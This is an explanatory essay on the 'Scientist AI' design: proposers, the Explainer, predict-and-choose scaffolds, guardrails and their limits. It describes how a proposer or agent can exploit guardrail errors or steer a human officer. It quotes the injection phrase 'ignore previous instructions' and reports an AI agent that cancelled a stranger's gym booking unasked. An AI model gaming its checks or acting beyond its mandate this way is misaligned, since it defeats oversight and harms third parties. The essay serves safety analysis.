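Somebody must still choose Y. If Y is whether the project succeeds, asking whether poor patients will be able to afford the treatment has no expected information gain, unless affordability affects success. A proposer that maximises information about success would never ask that question, even if the board cares about it most. A positive gain also doesn't guarantee a better decision. For example, the prosecutor's test supplies 0.28 bits, but the judge makes as many mistakes as before.

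The calculation doesn't require a trained proposer. Bengio and colleagues claim in their 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments without reinforcement learning agents, which are trained by rewarding their actions. Expected gain is one way to do this. For 32 experiments with two possible results each, a scaffold would query the predictor for the theory's current probability. Then, for each experiment, it would query the probability of a positive result and the theory's probability after each of the two results. This takes 97 queries, and anyone can read the program that does the arithmetic. People still have to supply the theory and the 32 experiments.

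Engineers could instead train a proposer on what happens after its questions, for example by rewarding it whenever the foundation funds a project that succeeds. This would reward any question that leads to a success, including one that misleads the officer, even though it seems closer to what the foundation wants. If one application is a routine study with a 95% chance of success and another is a possible cure with a 30% chance, the proposer could get more reward by keeping her attention on the routine study. A proposer that seeks information about each project's outcome would ask about the cure, because there are 0.88 bits to gain there, compared with 0.29 for the routine study.

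Rewarding information gain can cause the same problem, depending on who measures the gain. If the proposer is rewarded for how far the officer changes her mind, it has a reason to write alarming questions and encourage her to overreact. Calculating the gain from the predictor's probabilities before anyone sees the question avoids this, if the predictor is accurate.

### The Explainer

The Scientist AI has its own proposer, called the Explainer. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe two ways for the predictor to answer a query. It can return a probability directly, or the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements whose truth is uncertain, and the predictor then estimates how likely these are and averages over them. Bengio and colleagues compare the second method to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out, except that the predictor assesses each step as a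 separate statement.

The simplest case has one intermediate statement z:

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose the officer asks about application 12, and the Explainer suggests "the pilot data are sound". The predictor gives this a 50% probability, and gives the project a 60% chance of success if the data are sound and 20% if they aren't. The overall chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 40%.

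Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to make the predictor's answers more coherent and more reliable on unfamiliar queries. Their example is a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence than a direct guess. The system can also show the sketch to the user as an explanation. According to the 2025 paper, a person or another AI can then ask the system to justify each argument in more depth.

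If all the predictor's probabilities were exact, the Explainer could not steer the result, because the formula is a rule of probability and would give 0.4 for every choice of z. With an imperfect predictor, different statements give slightly different answers, so the Explainer can influence the result by choosing among them. Suppose the answers from 1,000 possible statements have independent, normally distributed errors around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest answer would typically be about 0.5, enough for the board to fund the project. Averaging over statements sampled without regard to their effect would keep the answer close to 0.4.

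Much therefore depends on how engineers train the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues use Q for the predictor's full output, with or without the Explainer, so their ban on training by consequences should apply to the Explainer too. Their safety argument does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An explanation can also mislead its reader even when the number is right. Three true statements in favour of application 12, picked from a longer, more mixed set, would affect the officer much as the prosecutor's test affects the judge.

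### Asking the oracle what to ask

An oracle could propose its own questions. *first and last questions for gpt 5* lists questions for an oracle, including "What question would be best to ask you", judged by the research group's goals. One entrant in *Contest* suggested asking the oracle for an ordered list of the questions people should ask it. The entrant argued that this question includes all others, because only the oracle knows what it knows, so it can best judge what people would find useful. A refined version would rank the questions by a weighted list of human values.

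Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle needs people to supply the options. He also asked how anyone could score a counterfactual oracle's list of questions, since the oracle is rewarded only when nobody sees the list.

The board could satisfy him on the low-bandwidth version by writing 32 questions and letting the oracle pick one. The choice would convey five bits, and the officer could compare the result with a question drawn at random. But people would then have written all the questions, and the entrant's point was that they may not know which ones to write. The ranking the entrant proposed would also convey much more than a single choice. Ten questions can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so ranking them would convey about 22 bits, and ranking 32 questions would convey about 118.

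In another exchange in the thread, a commenter described a possible method for the counterfactual oracle. When nobody sees the oracle's answer, an expert writes one, and a program rewards the oracle for how closely its answer matches the expert's. The commenter added that this gives only human-level performance. If the method were used to generate a list of questions, the oracle would produce the ones an expert would have asked anyway.

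A second reply to the entrant is that if people take their next questions from the oracle's list, a hostile oracle can use one episode to make them more vulnerable in the next. This would give it back the memory between episodes that the design was supposed to remove.

Asking an oracle to propose questions can also fail harmlessly. In an older thread, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, someone proposes asking "What question or questions should I ask you?", with "should" defined by the asker's own values. The imagined response is that the asker should ask that same question. If it is the best question, this answer is correct but gives the asker no new information.

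### Safeguards on a proposer

The officer could ask for a short list of questions and choose one herself. Even weak models benefited from this in the experiments on choosing among proposals, so a person who can't write a good question may still recognise one. But a list gives the proposer more ways to send a message. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick five questions from 1,000, so the list can carry about 43 bits, compared with ten for a single question. If she reacts only to the question she asks and its answer, the limit on harm is still multiplied by only 1,000.

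Her choice reduces the proposer's influence only if the proposer can't predict it. A list of four dull questions and one interesting one leaves her little real choice. She also can't see what the proposer left out. If 100 of the 1,000 questions favour application 12, a random list of five would contain only such questions about once in 110,000 draws, but a proposer can produce that list every time. Adding her own questions to the list would help, for the same reason that a second question helps against the prosecutor's test.

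Random choice limits the proposer more strictly. If a program draws one question at random from the approved pool, the chance of harm is the average over the pool instead of the sum, which removes the factor of 1,000. It also removes most of the benefit. If ten of the 1,000 questions are really valuable, a single draw picks one of them 1% of the time.

A compromise is to let the proposer pick s of the M questions and draw at random from those. Each question then has at most a 1/s chance of being asked, so

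P(harm) ≤ (1/s) Σ_q Σₜ P(a(q, t) causes harm)

and the limit is M/s times the average for a single question. If the proposer picks 100 from 1,000, the factor is 10, or 3.3 bits. If it includes all ten valuable questions among its 100, the chance of drawing one rises from 1% to 10%. A smaller s makes the proposer more useful and more influential in the same proportion, so the board can set the trade-off explicitly.

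Both versions depend on which questions are in the pool. If the proposer wrote the 1,000 questions, someone has to approve them. Checking took 13 minutes per question in Bosse and colleagues' study, and at that rate the whole pool would take about 217 hours. A reviewer who approves each question separately may not notice that none of the 1,000 is about the patients. The draw must also be final, because an officer who redraws until she likes the question is choosing it herself.

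The scaffold could help with approval by treating each proposed question as a possible action and using the guardrail to estimate how likely it is to cause harm. But a proposer can search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly accepts one harmful question in 1,000, a proposer that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming the mistakes are independent. The guardrail also checks only for the harms its operators specify, which probably don't include funding the wrong application.

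Engineers can also train the proposer separately from the predictor, with different data and no shared reward. This makes it harder, but not impossible, for the two systems to coordinate questions and answers. In *Contest*, someone suggested comparing several oracles, reasoning that honest ones would agree on the best true answer. A commenter replied that dishonest ones might also agree if one way of lying benefits them most.

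Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor is unlikely because it would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. But an AI system that proposes the queries can supply that coordination without the predictor's cooperation, by finding scattered errors that all favour the same outcome. Suppose the predictor is badly wrong about one query in 10,000. An officer who asks 100 ordinary questions has about a 1% chance of encountering such an error, while a proposer that has learned where the errors are can find one every time. Hiding the predictor's answers from the proposer would make these errors much harder to find, but the proposer would then have to write all its questions in advance.

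## Repeated questions that turn a predictor into a planner

A short program can replace both the proposer and the programme officer. Suppose the foundation has funded application 12, a clinical trial, and wants it to enrol 400 patients by the end of the year. Every Monday the program lists 1,000 things the foundation could do that week, such as buying advertisements, hiring a nurse or writing to a hospital. For each one, it queries the predictor for the probability of reaching 400 patients. It then carries out the action with the highest probability and records the result.

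### The predict-and-choose loop

In week t, the scaffold picks the action a from its list that maximises

Q(goal | hₜ, do(a))

where hₜ is the record of everything that has happened so far and do(a) means that the foundation carries out a. The do-term separates the effect of an action from what the action reveals. Trials that hire extra nurses may already be going well, so simply learning that this one had hired a nurse could raise the estimate even if the nurse made no difference.

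No single query contains a plan, but the scaffold's actions still form one because the predictor's estimates have to account for later weeks, including what the scaffold will do in them. Suppose the best advertisement would raise the probability of success from 40% to 43%. Buying access to a patient registry would enrol nobody this week, but it would raise the probability to 46% because the scaffold could use the registry from next week onwards. The scaffold therefore buys access, and the following Monday its best action is probably to write to patients in the registry. An observer would see these actions as a two-step plan.

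The loop can favour less welcome steps for the same reason. A bigger budget makes almost every later action easier, and so does having fewer people who can stop the trial. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that power-seeking and self-preservation are useful for nearly any goal. This can happen even if the predictor is honest and has no goals of its own. If more money would help the trial enrol patients, an accurate predictor predicts that, and the scaffold acts on the prediction.

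Bengio and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that a user could build such a loop by accident. They describe the predictor as supplying the intelligence, and the scaffold as supplying the goal and the means of acting. The record hₜ also gives the system the memory that the stateless predictor lacks, and therefore some awareness of its own situation. They see a related risk in asking the predictor for whole plans, because picking the most probable plans might mimic maximising a reward, even though training never used one.

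According to the 2026 paper's abstract, its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, present such an arrangement as a safety design. An external scaffold receives the goal and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their consequences before any are taken. If the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The installation goes ahead only if these estimates meet fixed thresholds.

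### Tools and agents

People debated whether powerful AI systems would remain advisers long before anyone proposed the Scientist AI. In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that they could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. A tool, as he called this kind of system, calculates which action would maximise some quantity and summarises the result for a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software, and he expected the same of a very capable AI.

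In the foundation's scaffold, the tool and the agent use the same predictor and differ by about one line of code. The program is a tool if it prints the winning action for the officer to consider, and an agent if it carries the action out.

A display can still influence its reader. In a comment thread under Karnofsky's essay, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter imagines a system that must eliminate a disease and chooses its report by the predicted effect on the patient. The system writes something so frightening that the patient dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Someone replies that a real tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it, but concedes that each refinement of the definition makes it harder to claim that nearly all powerful AI systems will be tools.

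In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons for doubting that tools will last. The first is economic. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed, so a competitor that drops the review has a large advantage. Reviewers may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, Gwern writes, victories came increasingly from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a misclick.

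Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do and should perform at least as well. It can also decide which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next.

That argument depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting helps, and it concerns performance, not safety. Many of Gwern's examples are also choices about computation, such as which parts of an input to examine closely. A scaffold could make those choices without being able to spend the foundation's money. Experiments require action in the world, but a person can carry out the ones a program selects.

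*Tools want to become agents* makes what it calls a weaker argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan using the available resources, the AI itself is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so an honest answer might be to let the AI act. In the foundation's loop, "let the scaffold spend without approval" could easily score higher than any advertisement. The board can keep that action off the list, but it would have to recognise every variation of it.

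Later writers mostly side with Gwern. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their engineers intend, and that companies build agents because customers want them. *AGI isn't just a technology* says that agency "seems inevitable". *LLMs as a planning overhang* adds that language models that plan well as tools would speed up the arrival of dangerous agents. It therefore considers developing agents sooner, contrary to the usual advice, while there is less planning ability for them to use.

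However, autonomy comes in degrees, and a trading program can act alone within tight limits. The part of an AI system that takes the most resources to build could also remain a predictor trained on fixed data, with a thin layer of agency on top, as in Lu and Bengio's design.

Gwern seems to have been right about the commercial pressure. Lu and Bengio describe the field as moving from chatbots that answer questions to agents that work out for themselves how to reach a goal. But this shows only that people connect predictors to scaffolds. Whether a predictor would develop goals without a scaffold depends on how engineers train it.

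### Why the best-scored action is overrated

A scaffold that picks the action with the highest score tends to pick an overestimate, as the Explainer could when choosing among 1,000 statements. Suppose each of the 1,000 actions on the list would give the trial a 40% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The largest overestimate would average about 3.24 standard deviations, or 16 points, so the chosen action would appear to have about a 56% chance. The scaffold's log would show a 16-point improvement even though the search had gained nothing.

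Real actions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true probabilities are also normally distributed, the average overestimate is

mσ² / √(s² + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, s is the standard deviation of the true probabilities, and m is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. With both deviations at five points and an average action at 40%, the winner of 1,000 scores about 63% and really has about a 51% chance. If the scaffold searches a million actions instead, m rises to 4.86, the winner's score rises to 74% and its true chance rises to 57%. More search finds a better action, but it also makes the score more misleading.

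This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the predictor overestimates every action in the trial by ten points, the ranking doesn't change. If the actions are equally good and any two errors have a correlation of 0.75, the average overestimate for the top-ranked action halves, to 1.6 standard deviations.

Search also favours the actions for which the predictor is least accurate. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 actions are familiar, with errors of about two points, and ten are unusual, with errors of about ten points. If all 1,000 are equally good, the search picks one of the ten unusual actions about 95% of the time. An accuracy test on randomly chosen actions would hardly reveal the problem, because about 99% of the actions tested would be familiar.

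If the predictor returned the exact Bayesian posterior from a sound prior, the overestimate would disappear on average. The posterior allows for the chance that promising evidence is a fluke, so actions that score 60% would succeed about 60% of the time, even when the scaffold picked them from a long list. The overestimate therefore comes from the gap between the trained predictor and its target. Operators can partly correct for it by moving each score towards the average. In the example with equal deviations, the right correction halves the winner's lead, from 23 points to 11.5. To make this correction, operators need to know how large the errors are among the actions the search selects.

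The other problem is that the goal may be badly worded, which even a perfect predictor would not solve. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues connect this problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it. They fear that a small ambiguity in an instruction could cause serious harm when a capable system searches for ways to satisfy the instruction. For example, enrolling 400 patients who don't have the disease would meet the foundation's target, so an accurate predictor would give that action a very high score.

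Lu and Bengio recount an everyday case reported by ABC News. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the front, which moved him to third. He hadn't told it to remove anyone. When he asked it to reverse the change, it could not restore the booking.

### Checking actions with a guardrail

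A guardrail reverses the loop. The question is always "How likely is harm from this action?", but the system under inspection supplies the action. The foundation's scaffold might run its winning action through this check each Monday before carrying it out.

In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper, the guardrail considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the rule is "do not harm patients". Under one interpretation, harm means physical injury, and a study visit has a 3% chance of causing it. Under another, harm means distress, and the chance is 4%. The probability of violating at least one could be as high as 7%, in which case the action would fail a 5% threshold even though it would pass under either interpretation alone. After a rejection,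 the operators might refer the decision to a person or use a simpler system with narrower powers.

They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because otherwise the AI could propose actions whose consequences the guardrail cannot predict. They would let the guardrail spend extra computing time on suspicious cases, generating explanations that reduce its uncertainty before it decides. They say more research is needed to establish whether any guardrail could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals.

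The 2026 paper gives a more exact rule for deciding whether to release an answer. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases the answer with the odds if it withholds it. The predictor estimates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

where H is the harm, c is the context and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A negative difference counts as zero. The system withholds the answer if Δ is at or above a threshold α.

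Because the rule uses odds, it is stricter about small risks that double than about large risks that grow by a smaller proportion. With α = 0.5, the system withholds an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2% (Δ = 0.70) but releases one that would raise it from 40% to 50% (Δ = 0.41), although the second adds ten times as many percentage points. Operators could lower α or add a limit on the absolute increase.

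The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. But blocking a warning that a trial drug is contaminated could be more dangerous than releasing it. Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis, and that an agent needs a conservative default action.

### How small risks and errors accumulate

A guardrail that works perfectly still lets through every risk below its threshold. If each of N actions independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability that at least one does is

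1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With weekly actions that each carry a 1% risk, the foundation would have a 41% chance of causing harm within a year. To keep the yearly figure below 1%, it could limit each action's risk to about one in 5,200. This limit holds even if the risks are not independent, because the probability of at least one harm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

Small increases in the odds of harm can also add up under the 2026 rule. Suppose 50 releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.5, and the increases are additive. A risk that starts at one in a thousand ends at about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a second limit for the whole deployment. They suggest dividing it among the releases in advance or keeping a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

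Errors accumulate over an agent's proposals as they do over a proposer's questions. If a guardrail approves 1% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 300 different harmful proposals has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. Repeating a proposal doesn't raise this chance, because a stateless predictor gives the same answer each time.

Operators can limit that number, for example by stopping the scaffold after three rejections and having a person look at the log. A run of harmful proposals then has only about a 3% chance of getting one approved. This would also stop a well-behaved scaffold if the guardrail sometimes rejects harmless actions. If it rejects one harmless action in 20, the scaffold would reach three rejections after about 60 actions.

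Selection makes the errors worse here too, even when its purpose is to reduce risk. Suppose the scaffold chooses the action with the lowest estimated risk from 1,000 actions that each have a true risk of 5%. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the chosen action appears to have a risk of about 1%. It would pass a 2% threshold, though all 1,000 actions should fail it.

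### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a guardrail could offer more than a best estimate. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct. Averaging their predictions is dangerous if the correct member is in the minority. Relying on whichever member predicts the most harm is always safe, but a single implausible theory could then block everything. The paper's compromise is to consider both a theory's plausibility and the harm it predicts.

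Suppose the foundation is considering a higher dose for its trial, and four theories about the drug remain.

| Theory | Plausibility | Predicted risk of harm | Plausibility × risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.0020 |
| C | 8% | 30% | 0.0240 |
| D | 2% | 90% | 0.0180 |

The last column adds up to an average risk of 4.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would approve the dose. The cautious method instead uses the 30% estimate from C, the theory with the largest product, and rejects the dose.

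Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the cautious theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk. The proof requires the true theory to be among the candidates and every observation to be an independent draw from the same unchanging source. They don't specify how much data is enough. A scaffold's observations would violate the second condition, because its actions affect what it observes next.

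A second bound allows for this. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the threshold in the 2026 paper.) The guardrail then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it kept. For the trial drug, an α of 0.1 keeps only A and B and gives a risk of 1%. An α of 0.05 adds C and gives 30%, while an α of 0.01 adds D and gives 90%.

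With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting figure is never below the true risk, provided that

α < δP

where P is the plausibility that the guardrail gave to the true theory before seeing any data. Nobody knows P. If it were one in a million, a 95% guarantee would require an α below 0.00000005, and the guardrail would have to take a huge number of unlikely theories seriously. A weaker bound avoids the list by dividing the largest product in the table by δP. But even with P at 20% and δ at 5%, this gives 0.024 / 0.01 = 2.4 for the trial drug, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

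The stronger bound covers all times and all possible actions at once, so the 5% chance of failure does not grow with the number of proposals. It can fail only if the true theory drops off the list, because no action can look safer than it is while that theory remains. Searching through a million actions therefore gives an agent no advantage over proposing a single one.

This holds only if the guardrail calculates the plausibilities and risks exactly. In practice a neural network would have to approximate them, and the approximation would have errors that a search could find. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

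The 2024 paper also considers tampering with the records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough α the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once tampering has succeeded, the data begin to favour the wrong theory.

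### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden binary digits determine each arm's average payout, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally plausible at the start. An agent makes up to 25 pulls and learns from the payouts. It seeks high payouts, but the machine explodes if any payout exceeds a limit, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety, much as profit can.

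For comparison, one guardrail used the true theory. With a strict threshold, it prevented nearly all explosions. When it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, explosions became common, even though every estimate was correct. If each of the 25 actions carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion would be about 93%.

A guardrail that averaged over the theories also prevented all explosions at strict thresholds and failed often at looser ones. The cautious guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to zero, it rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. It rejected few actions when α was close to one, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The 95% guarantee would apply only if α were below about 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

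The overall accuracy of the estimates was also misleading. At larger values of α, the cautious guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theory guaranteed, but mainly for less dangerous arms, where overestimates mattered least. For arms with a true 50% risk, it usually underestimated the risk.

### Harms outside the guarantees

The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds too much risk even behind its guardrail. It relies on the idea that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each. If each of these 10,000 errors occurred in one predictor in 100, independently of the others, about one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make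 them all.

An agentic scaffold can undermine this reasoning in two ways. First, the paper considers only harms that a single error is unlikely to cause, but a scaffold with access to the foundation's bank account might do serious damage after one wrong approval. Second, a search for high-scoring actions can bring scattered errors together, as a proposer can, even if nothing inside the predictor coordinates them. So it is reasonable for the paper to exclude the safety of agentic scaffolds from its guarantees. The paper does require scaffolds to make every choice by explicit criteria that people can audit, but "take the action most likely to enrol 400 patients" meets that requirement.

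Misuse is also out of scope, and an AI's honesty does not prevent it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose advice reaches both a defender and an attacker. In one example, a treasure is in one of two places, and each player searches one place. If only one player finds it, that player gets a full point. Otherwise, each gets half a point. Without advice, each player averages 0.5. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 0.75, but if it tells both players, each averages 0.5 again.

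Mattsson and colleagues also prove that, in a large class of games, public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy lets an equally capable attacker find his. In other games, revealing only part of the information can help the defender alone. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer to the same query provides this kind of public advice, so the foundation would have to control who can ask or withhold some answers from everyone.

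The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover adversarial queries either, although its authors expect the design to resist some of them. The system records outside text as something that somebody said. If a hospital's email contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that the email contains those words rather than an instruction to follow. The authors acknowledge that this would not stop an attack on the recording software.

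The guarantees also don't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they apply only to a single predictor. The 2025 paper suggests using a second copy of the Scientist AI to check the first, but future research still needs to establish whether the safety argument works when several predictors interact.

Lu and Bengio accept that a predictor alone is not enough and propose adding other controls. Separate software would limit which tools, accounts and network connections the scaffold can use. Independent programs would check that an action is authorised and has the right target. A monitoring system would receive a copy of the agent's every action through a one-way channel, so that the agent could not alter the system. Some of these controls don't depend on a probability. For example, if the foundation's bank refuses any payment above $10,000 without two signatures,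 it will refuse such a payment even when the predictor has wrongly rated it safe.
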